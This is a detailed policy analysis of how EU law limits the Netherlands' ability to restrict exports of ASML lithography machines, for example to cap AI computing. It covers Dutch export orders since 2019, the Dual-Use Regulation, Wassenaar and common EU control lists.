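# The Netherlands' stance on AI risk and the limits of EU law on what it can promise

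## The Dutch place in chip production and the EU's legal powers

The Netherlands, an EU member state, is home to ASML, the only company in the world that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. These machines print the finest patterns on advanced computer chips, including the AI accelerators used to train and run large AI models. The Dutch government licenses exports of ASML's advanced machines, currently on grounds of national security. Some researchers who fear a catastrophe from more capable AI would like governments to use such controls to slow or cap the growth of computing power worldwide. Whether the Netherlands could join such a plan depends partly on what its politicians want and partly on EU law, which reserves most of trade policy to the Union and since 2024 has included a common law on AI, the AI Act.

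### From silicon to AI accelerator

Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI accelerators, owns no chip factories. Its chips are made by TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer that buys its most important machines from ASML. Fortune (2024) put Nvidia's share of AI chip design above 90% and described TSMC as having a near-monopoly on making the chips. Google has since become a serious second designer, but TSMC makes its chips too, so they also depend on ASML.

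Lithography uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. A chipmaker coats a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, with a light-sensitive chemical. The lithography machine uses a mask, a stencil of the circuit, to project a pattern of light onto the wafer, and the coating changes where the light falls. Other machines then etch away material or add more, and the process repeats for the next layer. A leading processor has more than 70 layers and over 100 billion transistors, according to The Economist's *Race on to build complex machines producing AI chips*.

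The smallest pattern a machine can print depends mainly on the wavelength of its light and the numerical aperture of its optics, a measure of how wide a cone of light they gather. As a rule of thumb, the smallest feature equals k × wavelength ÷ aperture, where k is a factor for the quality of the process. ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 to 248 nanometres and print features down to about 38 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. With k near 0.32, an aperture of 0.33 gives features of 13 nanometres, and the newest optics, at 0.55, give 8. ASML quotes the same figures for its two families of EUV machine. Chipmakers need EUV for the most intricate layers and DUV for the rest. They can also print finer features with DUV than a single exposure allows by splitting one pattern into several exposures, though this is slower and more complicated. Chinese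 chipmakers, who cannot buy EUV machines, use this method to get more out of DUV machines, which is why governments argue about DUV.

ASML has no close rivals, so its monopoly may end eventually, but probably not soon. Even in less advanced lithography, it has over 90% of the market, according to The Economist. Canon, in Japan, sells a machine that stamps patterns instead of projecting them, but it is slower and prone to repeating defects. A Chinese state firm is reportedly working on a DUV machine. To build an EUV machine, China would need a substitute for ASML's network of more than 5,000 specialised suppliers. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview that China might have some EUV capacity by the end of the decade.

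In the same interview, Patel calculated how many EUV machines it takes to make the chips for a one-gigawatt AI data centre. Filling one with Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers from TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Each wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes, and memory chips and a few other processors bring the total to roughly 2 million. A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it completes about 590,000 passes a year. A gigawatt of AI chips therefore occupies about three and a half EUV machines for a year. Together those machines cost around $1.2 billion, while the data centre costs around $50 billion.

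Patel estimated that ASML would make about 70 EUV machines in 2026 and a little over 100 a year by 2030, and expected ASML to be the tightest constraint on AI computing by 2028 or 2029. The output forecast may be too low. Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* that ASML had planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028. If that growth applied to EUV machines, 70 a year would become nearly 120 by 2028. Even so, ASML warned in October that its planned supply will not fully meet AI-driven demand in either year, Euronews reported in *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026).

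A country as small as the Netherlands has a say in chip production because ASML ships so few EUV machines. ASML assembles each one near Eindhoven, takes it apart, flies it out on several planes and rebuilds it at the customer's factory. A few dozen of these large shipments leave the country each year, and the government can require a licence for each one going outside the EU.

But the Netherlands has only partial control over chip output. The EUV machines' light source comes from San Diego and another main component from Connecticut, which helps the US government claim a say of its own, and the optics come from Carl Zeiss in Germany. Chipmakers already have 250 to 300 EUV machines. By Patel's ratio, those could produce enough chips for 70 to 85 gigawatts a year if they made only AI chips. Stopping all new machines would keep capacity roughly where it is for as long as the existing ones kept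 running.

### What a limit could mean

A government could limit chips or chipmaking equipment in several ways, which would have different effects on the amount of AI computing in the world.

The Netherlands could refuse exports to one country. Western controls on chip equipment for China work this way, and are meant to keep a capability from a rival. As long as ASML has more orders than machines, the effect on total chip output is probably small, since an EUV machine that a Chinese firm cannot buy goes to TSMC or Samsung.

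A quota on all exports would limit the number of machines sold abroad each year, whoever the buyer. ASML's biggest customers do most of their advanced manufacturing in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, so an EU export quota would come close to capping the growth of world capacity. A production ceiling would go further by also covering products that are never exported. It could apply to ASML's machines or to the chips that others make with them.

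A ceiling on training compute applies to AI developers rather than chip factories. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. It combines this ceiling with export controls on AI chips and the inputs for making them, because the ceiling is hard to enforce if countries outside the treaty can buy hardware freely.

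*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Two include caps on chip production, and the same two include export controls on chipmaking equipment. As a group, the proposals focus more on monitoring chips inside data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, think governments could halt new chip production if they had to, because there are so few factories and only one EUV supplier. They are judging technical feasibility and expressly leave aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which account for much of the difficulty for the Netherlands.

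### Which powers the EU holds

The EU has only the powers, called competences, that its member states have given it by treaty. Articles 2 to 6 of the TFEU, one of the EU's two main treaties, sort these competences by how much room they leave national governments. The text in force is EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2016).

In a field of exclusive competence, only the EU may pass binding law, and a member state may act only if the EU empowers it to or in order to carry out EU law. Monetary policy in the euro area is one such field, so the Dutch central bank cannot set its own interest rate. Article 3 also lists the common commercial policy, the EU's trade policy towards non-EU countries, so a Dutch tariff on Chinese cars would be unlawful even if the Dutch parliament voted for it. Export rules are part of trade policy too, so the Dutch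 licence requirement for certain DUV machines needs a basis in EU law. The Dual-Use Regulation, which sets common rules for exporting goods with both civilian and military uses, provides that basis by leaving member states some room for their own controls.

Under shared competence, both the EU and the member states may legislate, but the member states may do so only to the extent that the EU has not. Article 4 lists the environment, energy, consumer protection and, most important here, the internal market. The AI Act rests mainly on the internal-market power in Article 114. Before the Act, the Netherlands could have written its own rules for companies that sell general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It can no longer do so on any point that the Act settles completely. Lawyers call this loss of power pre-emption, and they can disagree about whether a given EU law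 has settled a point completely.

The EU's powers are weakest in areas of supporting competence. Under Article 6, it may assist and coordinate member states' work in fields such as education, culture and industry, but it may not use this power to harmonise national laws. For example, it can pay for student exchanges but cannot write the Dutch school curriculum.

National security is separate from all three. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, the other main treaty, leaves it as "the sole responsibility of each Member State". But the EU's Court of Justice has held that invoking national security does not exempt a government from EU law where that law applies. In the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, Article 35 forbids limits on exports from one member state to another, and Article 36 allows exceptions on grounds that include public security.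 A Dutch cap that held back machines for a chip factory in Ireland would have to qualify for one of those exceptions. A cap on machines for Taiwan would fall under the common commercial policy, which has its own security exceptions.

The possible limits therefore fall under different areas of law and policy. Refusing exports and setting an export quota are trade policy, at least in the first instance. A ceiling on training compute overlaps with the AI Act. A production ceiling is the hardest to classify, because lawyers could treat it as internal-market law, industrial policy or, if its real aim were to restrict supply abroad, a trade measure.

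### Who acts for the Netherlands

The minister for foreign trade decides on export licences and has discretion in each case. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, of the social-liberal party D66, has held the post since prime minister Rob Jetten's cabinet took office on 23 February 2026 (Dutch government, 2026). When an earlier minister, Reinette Klever, extended the licence requirement to more DUV machines, the Dutch government's *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) gave security as the reason and stressed that officials would assess each application separately. The minister also has to respond to the US government. Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026) reports that on 26 November Sjoerdsma told members of parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" over a US bill that would restrict ASML's business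 in China.

Willemijn Aerdts, also of D66, is responsible for AI policy. The Dutch government's English profile, *Willemijn Aerdts*, uses the title Minister for the Digital Economy and Sovereignty, but in the Netherlands Aerdts is a state secretary, a rank below minister, at the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Climate. The Dutch Senate's *Willemijn Aerdts* lists AI and algorithms among the post's tasks, along with representing the country in EU and international forums on digital policy.

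A limit on chip machines for the sake of AI safety would thus fall partly to Sjoerdsma, because of the instrument, and partly to Aerdts, because of the purpose. They and the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, sent parliament a joint international AI strategy in July 2026, in which the Dutch government promises to work in Brussels for "effective and workable" European AI legislation.

Parliament does not grant licences, but its members can influence the cabinet through motions and questions. Ministers can decline to carry out a motion, though this does them some political damage. They have to answer questions, but the answers can take several weeks. On 27 February 2026, El Boujdaini, a D66 member, asked Aerdts about a report that the US government had told its diplomats to fight foreign data sovereignty initiatives. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2026),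 the official record of written questions, dates the reply to 20 April.

EU legislation takes a longer route, which begins when the European Commission publishes a proposal. Civil servants from the Dutch ministries involved draft a BNC fiche, the cabinet's first written assessment, which covers whether the EU has the legal power to act, whether it should use that power, and what the proposal would cost. The cabinet normally sends the fiche to parliament within six weeks. The House of Representatives can speed this up by placing a scrutiny reservation, which signals that it wants to shape the Dutch position early. The cabinet should then give its provisional view within three weeks of the proposal's publication, and a debate follows within four weeks of the House's decision. The debate aims to produce a written agreement on what ministers will report back during the negotiations. The Dutch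 House of Representatives' *List of EU priorities 2026* (2026), which sets out this procedure, marks both a new Chips Act and the Cloud and AI Development Act for extra attention. The House can also object that a matter belongs at national level. If a third of the EU's national parliaments do the same, the Commission must reconsider its proposal, though it need not withdraw it.

Dutch diplomats follow instructions from The Hague when they negotiate in the working groups of the Council, the EU institution where national ministers meet. Members of parliament can question the responsible minister before each Council meeting. Once the Council has a common position, it negotiates the final wording with the European Parliament and the Commission in a trilogue, then votes on the result. Most trade and internal-market laws need only a qualified majority, so the Netherlands can be outvoted.

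Even if a Dutch cabinet concluded that AI had become too dangerous, it would not have all the powers it needed to offer other governments a cap on EUV machines. Sjoerdsma could refuse a licence for a particular shipment if he had a security ground that held up in court. But a promise to Washington and Beijing that no more than 50 machines a year would leave the country would be a commitment on trade policy, which the Netherlands has handed to the EU. A promise to cap training compute would be constrained by an EU AI law that the Netherlands cannot amend alone.

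## The Dutch government's case for keeping export licences national

The Dutch government accepts that the EU sets common rules for exporting sensitive technology, but it wants to keep deciding on each sale itself. In *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen* (2026), a set of written answers to the House of Representatives (the Tweede Kamer), trade minister Sjoerdsma said that each country ultimately decides which export controls it needs to protect its national security.

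A good practical argument supports the principle. Whether a chip machine is dangerous depends on who runs it and what they make with it. To judge that, an official needs to know who owns the customer, whom it supplies and whether the machine might end up somewhere else. Much of this knowledge comes from intelligence services, which work for national governments and do not share everything they know. If the judgement is wrong, members of the Dutch parliament can question the minister responsible and force a resignation, whereas the European Parliament cannot dismiss a single commissioner, only the whole Commission.

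Ministers add that licensing is a narrow tool. In the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2024), the trade minister of the time told members that the government uses export control to protect security, not for trade policy or economic ends. The licence requirement is "country-neutral", meaning that it applies to a type of machine whatever its destination outside the EU, and officials assess each application separately. Sjoerdsma calls the approach "surgical". Ministers from three parties, the liberal VVD, the radical-right PVV and now D66, have defended it in much the same words, so it would probably survive another change of cabinet.

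### What EU law leaves to The Hague

In most cases, the European Union's Dual-Use Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), determines which exports need a licence. National authorities grant or refuse the licences.

Most controls apply to items on Annex I, the EU's common list. A company that wants to send a listed item out of the EU's customs territory needs a licence and applies for it in the member state where the company has its seat. ASML therefore applies in the Netherlands, even for a machine that leaves from a German airport. An individual licence covers one exporter and one end user, while a global licence can cover several end users or countries. Both normally last up to two years. For some exports to certain countries, the EU has issued general licences that any qualifying company can use without a separate application.

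Dutch officials assessing an application have to weigh the country's international commitments, sanctions, Dutch foreign and security policy, the intended use and the risk that the buyer will pass the item on. They may refuse a licence, or suspend or revoke one already granted. Other EU governments have a limited say. A member state that fears for its essential security interests can ask the Netherlands to refuse a licence, but the Netherlands may still grant it after up to ten working days of talks. Another member state can block a licence only if the item is on its territory, and it cannot block most exports to a short list of friendly countries.

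Article 4 is a catch-all for items outside Annex I. An exporter needs a licence once the authorities inform it that an item may help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles to carry them. A licence is also needed if they inform it that the item may be for military use in a country under an arms embargo, which includes using production equipment to make military goods. An exporter that already knows of any such use must report it, and the authorities then decide whether to require a licence.

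Article 4 is a poor fit for chipmaking machines because it depends on evidence about a particular sale, while a Chinese factory may supply phone makers and the army from the same production line. It also may not cover ordinary military use in China, because the regulation counts only embargoes with a formal basis, such as a Council decision or a binding UN resolution, and the EU's embargo on China comes from a political declaration by European leaders in 1989.

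Article 9 lets a government ban exports of a dual-use item outside Annex I, or require a licence for them, for reasons of public security or human rights, without having to show that a particular buyer has military plans. The government must notify the Commission and the other member states without delay and give precise reasons, but it needs nobody's approval. The Netherlands introduced its licence requirement for DUV machines under this article.

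Article 10 lets other member states use such a national list once the Commission has published it. If German officials learn that a German company is about to export something on the Dutch list, they can tell the company that the item may have a use that threatens public security or human rights. The company then needs a German licence, even if the item is not on Germany's own national list. The Dutch list has no effect in Germany unless German officials choose to do this.

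Ministers sometimes overstate these powers. Reinette Klever, trade minister in 2024, told members that export control is a national competence, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Kamminga en Martens-America* (2024). But a recital of the Dual-Use Regulation places national export measures within the common commercial policy, and the Netherlands grants licences because the regulation gives it that task. *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma* (2026) more carefully calls the regulation the leading legal framework for the Netherlands. The EU's lawmakers could amend it to take back some of the licensing power. The trade minister said in May 2024 that there was no European support for doing so, but this safeguard is political and could change.

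Article 9 covers only items outside Annex I. EUV machines are in Annex I, so the Netherlands cannot use Article 9 to ban or ration them as a class, even as part of a plan to cap chip production. It can refuse licences or attach restrictions to them, but only one application at a time.

### The Dutch measures since 2019

The Dutch government first restricted ASML's exports under existing rules. EUV machines already required a licence under the common list, and since 2019 the government has withheld the licence ASML needed to supply China, so ASML could not sell its most advanced product there. Because the government acted on a single licence, it did not have to publish an order with technical thresholds and reasons, as it later did for DUV machines.

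The first national order on chip equipment was the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders*, published in the Staatscourant, the Dutch government gazette. Liesje Schreinemacher, then trade minister, signed it in June 2023, and it took effect on 1 September. It rests on a Dutch decree that uses the discretion allowed by Article 9.

The order requires a licence for a DUV machine that meets two thresholds. One is that the smallest feature it can print, calculated as 0.25 × wavelength ÷ aperture, is 45 nanometres or less. ASML's immersion machines, which put a film of water between the lens and the wafer, use a wavelength of 193 nanometres and have an aperture of 1.35, which gives about 36 nanometres. A dry machine with an aperture of 0.93 gives 52, so ASML can export it without a licence under this order.

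The other threshold is overlay, which measures how accurately a machine places a new pattern on top of one it has already printed. Overlay matters most to chipmakers who must align the several DUV exposures that make up one fine pattern. Schreinemacher's order covered machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or better, which in ASML's range meant the NXT:2000i and newer immersion models. It also covered EUV pellicles, which are thin membranes that keep dust off the mask, and several kinds of equipment for growing or depositing thin layers on a wafer. Another Dutch company, ASM International, specialises in such layering equipment.

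Schreinemacher's reason was mainly military. According to the explanatory note, advanced chips can make a crucial contribution to some military applications, and buyers could use them to develop weapons systems and weapons of mass destruction. The government therefore wanted to check the end user and end use of each machine before it left the country.

Klever extended the order on 7 September 2024. The Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2024) adds immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres, a range that includes ASML's older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The legal basis was the same, and the reason was again that the machines could help make chips for advanced military applications. The Dutch government also said at the time that technological advances had increased the risk. ASML had already needed American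 permission for some sales of these two models, so the extension partly moved its applications from Washington to The Hague.

A separate national list took effect in December 2024, the *Regeling aanvullende controlemaatregelen op de Verordening producten voor tweeërlei gebruik* (Staatscourant, 2024). It covered other technologies, including equipment for industrial 3D printing.

Klever's next change to the chip order took effect on 1 April 2025 and covered more steps in chipmaking. The Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2025) adds tools that detect defects of 21 nanometres or smaller on patterned wafers, if they use one of several advanced techniques, such as a very fine electron beam. It also adds some tools that measure overlay to within 0.5 nanometres, more deposition and cleaning equipment, and software that optimises the masks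 for DUV lithography. ASML sells inspection tools, measurement tools and lithography software as well as lithography machines, so the change affected more of its business. Klever again cited advanced military applications and international peace and stability.

In November 2025 part of the Dutch list became European. The Commission had added the better DUV machines, EUV pellicles and some of the deposition equipment to Annex I, with effect from 15 November. The Staatscourant's *Intrekking van de Regeling aanvullende controlemaatregelen* (2025) removes these items from the national order and withdraws the separate list of December 2024 altogether, because everything on it had moved to Annex I. Dutch customs replaced the existing licences without asking companies to apply again. After these changes, the main chip items stood as follows:

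| Item | Threshold | Dutch control since | List from November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer immersion DUV machines | Overlay of 1.50 nm or better | September 2023 | EU Annex I |
| Older immersion DUV machines | Overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm | September 2024 | Dutch list |
| EUV pellicles | None | September 2023 | EU Annex I |
| Wafer-inspection tools | Defects of 21 nm or smaller | April 2025 | Dutch list |
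| Overlay-measurement tools | Accuracy of 0.5 nm or better | April 2025 | Dutch list |
| Mask-optimisation software | For DUV masks | April 2025 | Dutch list |

The Dutch government still decides on ASML's export licences for items in Annex I. But it can no longer drop the licence requirement for those items on its own, although it still can for the older DUV machines.

It is hard to tell how much the controls have cost ASML. The paperwork costs little. The ministry expected 24 applications from all Dutch companies together when the 2023 order took effect and about 20 a year after that, at a yearly cost to them of no more than €54,000. For the 2024 extension, it expected nine applications at first and then five a year. The commercial effect depends on how many applications the minister refuses, but Klever declined to give members refusal figures for particular destinations and referred them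 to ASML when they asked what the controls meant for the company.

The Dutch controls have clearly not closed the Chinese market to ASML. In a question to Sjoerdsma, Hoogeveen, a member for the right-wing party JA21, put China's share of ASML's revenue at 33% in 2025 and cited ASML's forecast of about 20% for 2026. The forecast fall may have causes other than the controls, such as rising demand from AI chipmakers elsewhere.

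### Spare parts and servicing

A lithography machine needs parts, software and visits from engineers for as long as it runs. The rules for parts are stricter than those for an engineer's work.

The Dutch orders cover parts and accessories "specially designed" for the listed equipment, so ASML needs a licence to send such a part to a customer in China, but not to send an ordinary screw. It also needs a licence to export software specially designed for using a listed machine, or the technical knowledge necessary to use the machine. Emailing either to someone outside the EU counts as an export.

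Article 8 of the Dual-Use Regulation covers technical assistance, which includes repair work by an engineer. For items in Annex I, a company needs a licence for this work only if it knows, or the authorities have told it, that the item may serve one of the weapons or military uses in Article 4. Even then, the article exempts the minimum work necessary to install, operate, maintain or repair a machine that has an export licence. The exemption does not cover machines that ASML delivered before they needed a licence, but servicing them still requires permission only if there is an Article 4 use. Member states may apply similar rules to items outside Annex I. In 2025 Klever added the Dutch Strategic Services Act as a legal basis for the chip order, and described the change as a matter of legal tidiness.

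Since April 2025 the Dutch order has also distinguished between keeping a machine running and making it faster. ASML needs a licence for equipment designed to raise a controlled DUV machine's output, measured in wafers per hour, by at least 1%. This is the closest the Dutch rules come to controlling how many chips a foreign factory can make.

Because licences normally expire after two years, the minister keeps some control over machines that are already in China. In September 2024 two VVD members, Kamminga and Martens-America, asked Klever about a report that the government might not renew licences for parts. They asked how many such licences there were for machines in China and how many would expire that year, but Klever would not tell them.

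The MATCH Act, a US bill on chip equipment, would replace this discretion with a presumption of refusal for servicing machines at certain customers, including machines ASML has already delivered. Quell reports that Sjoerdsma told members in November 2026 that the restrictions go "far, far too far" and might leave ASML unable to do business in China at all.

Control over spare parts would matter just as much for a worldwide limit on AI chips, because the EUV machines chipmakers already own would probably not run for long without new parts.

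### Which dangers the ministers name

The Dutch government does not give AI risk as a reason in any of the published orders.

Military AI would fit the reasons ministers give. If an army used Dutch equipment to make chips for a targeting system, that would be an advanced military application. A civilian developer losing control of a powerful model is a different kind of danger, because the developer's chips may come from a trusted factory in Taiwan and nobody in the supply chain needs to have a hostile purpose.

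In her explanation of the 2023 order, Schreinemacher warned not only of the risks from weapons but also of other significant long-term consequences for the public security of the Netherlands and its allies. A future minister might use this sentence, which could be read to include loss of control over AI, but Schreinemacher gave no examples and there is no sign that she had that in mind. Klever did not repeat the sentence in the explanations of 2024 and 2025. Klever did refer in 2025 to "unwanted (military) end use", where the brackets seem to leave room for non-military uses, but again gave no examples.

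When the cabinet's chip policy mentions AI, it is mostly as a market for chips. The Dutch government's *Brief van de ministers van Economische Zaken* (2025), a letter to parliament on the semiconductor industry, lists AI among the things that depend on chips, between communications and food production, with advanced military systems last.

The government would therefore need a new justification if it wanted to limit machines because of AI risk, and judges would have to decide whether that risk counts as a matter of public security. The government would also have to contradict what it has said licensing is for. Klever told members repeatedly in 2024 that the policy served to control exports and not to restrict them, and Sjoerdsma says that export control is no export ban. If the Netherlands wanted to allow only 50 EUV machines a year, the minister would have to explain what was wrong with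 selling TSMC the 51st when officials had found nothing wrong with the sale before it. The case-by-case principle helps the government resist American demands to refuse all sales to China, but it would also make a ceiling hard to justify.

### The way around a national list

National lists have a weakness, which the European Commission pointed out in a policy paper of January 2024. A company that cannot get a licence in one member state may move the goods to another that does not control them and export them from there. The Dutch cabinet's response of March 2024, *Kabinetsappreciatie witboek over Exportcontrole*, uses the Commission's term for this, "forum shopping".

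A Belgian trader could buy a wafer-inspection tool in the Netherlands and take it to Antwerp. The Dutch order would not apply, because it covers only exports to places outside the EU. If Belgium has no control of its own on such tools, the trader could then ship it to China unless Belgian officials stepped in under Article 10. To do that, they would have to find out about the sale in time and tell the trader that the tool may have a dangerous use.

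The Netherlands could address this itself under Article 11 of the regulation, which allows it to require a licence for the journey to Antwerp if the trader or the authorities know that the tool will leave the EU, if a direct export would need a Dutch licence, and if nobody will process the tool in Belgium. But this also works only if someone knows the real destination.

The danger is probably small for complete lithography machines, which are hard to move unnoticed and hard for a customer to get working without ASML's engineers. Parts, software and inspection tools are much easier to move. Companies elsewhere in the EU may also make similar products and sell them without a licence, in which case Dutch companies lose business and the Dutch control does little for security.

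The cabinet accepts most of this criticism. In its answers to parliament in May 2024, it acknowledged the risk of a European patchwork of national lists that makes controls less effective and competition less fair. To reduce that risk, it wants governments to tell each other earlier which controls they are planning and whether they will adopt those of others, which the regulation does not require. The Netherlands circulated a non-paper with proposals and gave the other member states a presentation on how it had drawn up its own list. The cabinet thinks the Commission can help coordinate but should not gain new powers.

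Coordination would make the Belgian case less likely because officials in Brussels would know what to look for, but they could still allow the tool to be exported. The system also started slowly. Other member states could not use Article 10 until the Commission published a compilation of national lists, which it first did on 20 October 2023, seven weeks after the Dutch order took effect. It published another in July 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026).

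The history of the newer DUV machines supports both sides. By the time they were added to Annex I, with international talks on control lists stalled, the Netherlands had been licensing their export on its own for more than two years. If it had waited for a common rule, ASML could have exported them without a Dutch licence throughout that time. But only the common rule obliged every member state to require a licence. For the older immersion machines and the inspection tools, the Netherlands still relies on other member states to act when they see a suspicious sale.

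## The case for common EU export controls

The European Commission agrees with the Dutch government that exporters of dangerous technology should need a licence, but it wants the 27 member states to decide together which technologies require one. It argued for this in its *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024), seven months after Schreinemacher signed the first Dutch order on chip equipment.

The Commission's argument starts with the EU treaties. In 1995 the EU's Court of Justice held in *Leifer* and *Werner* that a rule restricting exports falls under the common commercial policy, the EU's shared trade policy, even if the goods have military uses and the government acts for security reasons. A member state therefore cannot exempt a licence requirement from that policy by calling it a security measure.

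Governments have fought over this classification because it determines whether each of them has a veto. When they negotiated the first common rules on dual-use goods, between 1992 and 1994, they disagreed about whether the subject was trade or security, according to Bora and Rueda (2025), who write for a research centre at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. A qualified majority of governments can amend the Dual-Use Regulation together with the European Parliament if the subject is trade, but every government has to agree if it is foreign and security policy. The 1995 rulings favour treating it as trade. On that reading, the Dutch House of Representatives also cannot use the formal objection procedure for national parliaments, because the procedure does not apply in a field of exclusive competence.

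The rulings establish only that the EU may act. The Commission's first argument that it should is based on the single market and the risk of forum shopping. The mechanism meant to prevent forum shopping, under which one government can apply another's national list, works poorly. A government that publishes a list may never learn whether others apply it, because they must report the exports they refuse based on that list but not the ones they allow. Most governments were applying the published lists, or planned to, through individual notices to exporters. These notices are not public and may miss companies that officials do not know about, but in some countries they are the only method national law allows.

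Other European governments declined to follow the Netherlands' 2023 export limits, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Air Freight News (*Netherlands proposes stronger EU export control coordination after ASML episode*).

Rules for unlisted items also vary. According to a European Commission notice (2026), exporters in Flanders and Wallonia need a licence if they have grounds to suspect a weapons or military use covered by the regulation's catch-all. The notice does not mention Brussels, Belgium's third region. Companies that sell across borders have an interest in simpler rules. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, supports a more coordinated approach, and Bora and Rueda count ASML among the businesses open to reform.

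The Commission also thinks that a single member state is too easy to pressure. Allies can press it to copy their controls, and the countries that lose access can threaten to punish it. *The power of control*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, reports that China threatened the Netherlands with retaliation after the Dutch reached an understanding with two other countries on chip technology. The EU already offers some protection. If another country challenged a Dutch control at the World Trade Organization, the Commission would have to defend it, and the EU has a law for responding to economic coercion. But China might also retaliate against several member states for a Dutch decision, so their governments can fairly ask to be consulted first. The risk of retaliation may also make some of them reluctant to join a control on machines that their own companies do not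 make.

### How an item gets onto the common list

Even if the Commission considers a machine dangerous, it can add it to Annex I only to reflect commitments that governments have made elsewhere, mostly in four international groups known as export control regimes. The relevant one for chip equipment is the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which about 40 countries, including Russia but not China, agree on which conventional arms and dual-use goods to control.

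A Wassenaar member proposes a new item for the control list. The members' technical experts negotiate its definition and thresholds in confidence, and every member has to agree before it joins the list. The members then control it under their own laws. The EU has no seat in Wassenaar, but all its member states do except Cyprus, which as of 2024 had to apply controls on which it had no vote.

For EU members, the Commission turns the result into law through a delegated act, a regulation that EU lawmakers have empowered it to adopt by itself. Article 17 of the Dual-Use Regulation gives it that power for Annex I. The Commission consults national experts before adopting the act. The European Parliament and the Council then have two months to object, and either can block the act but not rewrite it. If they let it pass, every member state has to require a licence for the new item. The Commission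 normally adopts such an act once a year.

Because Wassenaar works by consensus, Russia can block any addition. In 2024 the Commission relied on published reports that Russia had blocked important controls on emerging technologies. In answers published by the Tweede Kamer, Dutch ministers confirmed that the export control regimes were failing to take important decisions and named Wassenaar and the Missile Technology Control Regime as the worst affected. They would not discuss any country's position because the talks are confidential. In a memorandum attached to the draft of its 2025 update, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/…* (2025), the Commission later directly attributed the small number of changes agreed in 2024 to Russia's behaviour since the invasion of Ukraine.

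The deadlock is partial, since the regimes still agreed changes in 2023, 2024 and 2025. But it delayed controls on advanced technology, where a delay of two or three years matters most, and it pushed some governments towards national lists. Spain adopted one in May 2023 that covered quantum computing and industrial 3D printing, and the Dutch order followed in June. Finland consulted the public on a draft that November, and France had a list by May 2024. Lithuania's 2023 list, by contrast, banned exports of aircraft engines, machinery and other goods that might help a foreign state wage war in Ukraine, so Lithuania would probably have needed it even if Wassenaar had been working.

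### From the white paper to new lists

In the white paper, the Commission proposed getting around Russia by letting the EU add a control to Annex I when all EU governments supported it but Wassenaar could not adopt it. The EU could do this through either an ordinary law or a delegated act. The Commission also proposed a forum where senior officials would discuss export controls, a recommendation on coordinating national lists, and an earlier evaluation of the Dual-Use Regulation. It raised, but did not formally propose, a new legal power to adopt common controls faster when the regimes had not acted. Bora and Rueda report that a European Parliament committee had gone further in 2023, when its draft recommendations suggested a European Export Control Agency to oversee the whole system.

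These ideas would move quite different things to Brussels:

| Idea | What would move to Brussels | What would stay in the capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated act for items that all member states support | Writing the control into a list that binds all 27 | Agreement to each new item, and licences |
| Ordinary EU law for the same items | The decision to list, taken by a Council majority and Parliament | Licences |
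| Faster power to act outside the regimes | The initiative, and perhaps the decision to list | Licences |
| Forum of senior officials | Discussion of strategy | All formal decisions |
| Recommendation on national lists | Earlier information about national plans | All formal decisions |
| European Export Control Agency | Oversight of how states apply the rules | Depends on the agency's mandate |

The Commission used a delegated act to introduce common controls. On 23 May 2025 the member states informed it that they had all accepted further commitments to control items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", according to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025). The Commission sent documents to Parliament and the Council on 5 June, consulted national experts a week later and adopted the act on 8 September. Neither institution blocked it, and it took effect on 15 November,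 less than six months after the member states had reported their agreement.

For chipmaking, the update added lithography equipment, etching equipment, and machines for atomic layer deposition, which build up a film one layer of atoms at a time. It also added some advanced computing chips. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, says the additions have their own "500" series of codes. Baker McKenzie (2023), another law firm, cited press reports that the Dutch wrote their 2023 order with later European adoption in mind. If so, the plan largely worked for the newer DUV machines.

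The legal basis is somewhat fragile. Article 17 refers to commitments that governments have accepted as members of the regimes or by ratifying treaties. The European Commission acknowledged in its memorandum that Wassenaar had not yet added some of these items to its own list. An exporter's lawyers might argue that a promise among EU governments does not become a Wassenaar commitment just because most of them belong to Wassenaar. The Commission could answer that Article 17 covers what the members have accepted, whether or not the group has published it.

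The EU's 2026 update also draws partly on additional commitments by member states, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from a customs software company, says the update takes effect on 20 November 2026 and lists new controls on equipment for EUV lithography and EUV masks, machines that deposit molybdenum and ruthenium, and tools that clean wafers one at a time. Neither source mentions the older immersion DUV machines, which therefore probably remain under Dutch control alone. The update also covers advanced computing chips with one or more digital processing units. This could include AI accelerators if they meet the technical thresholds, but the rule would apply only to those leaving the EU, and TSMC makes most AI accelerators in Taiwan.

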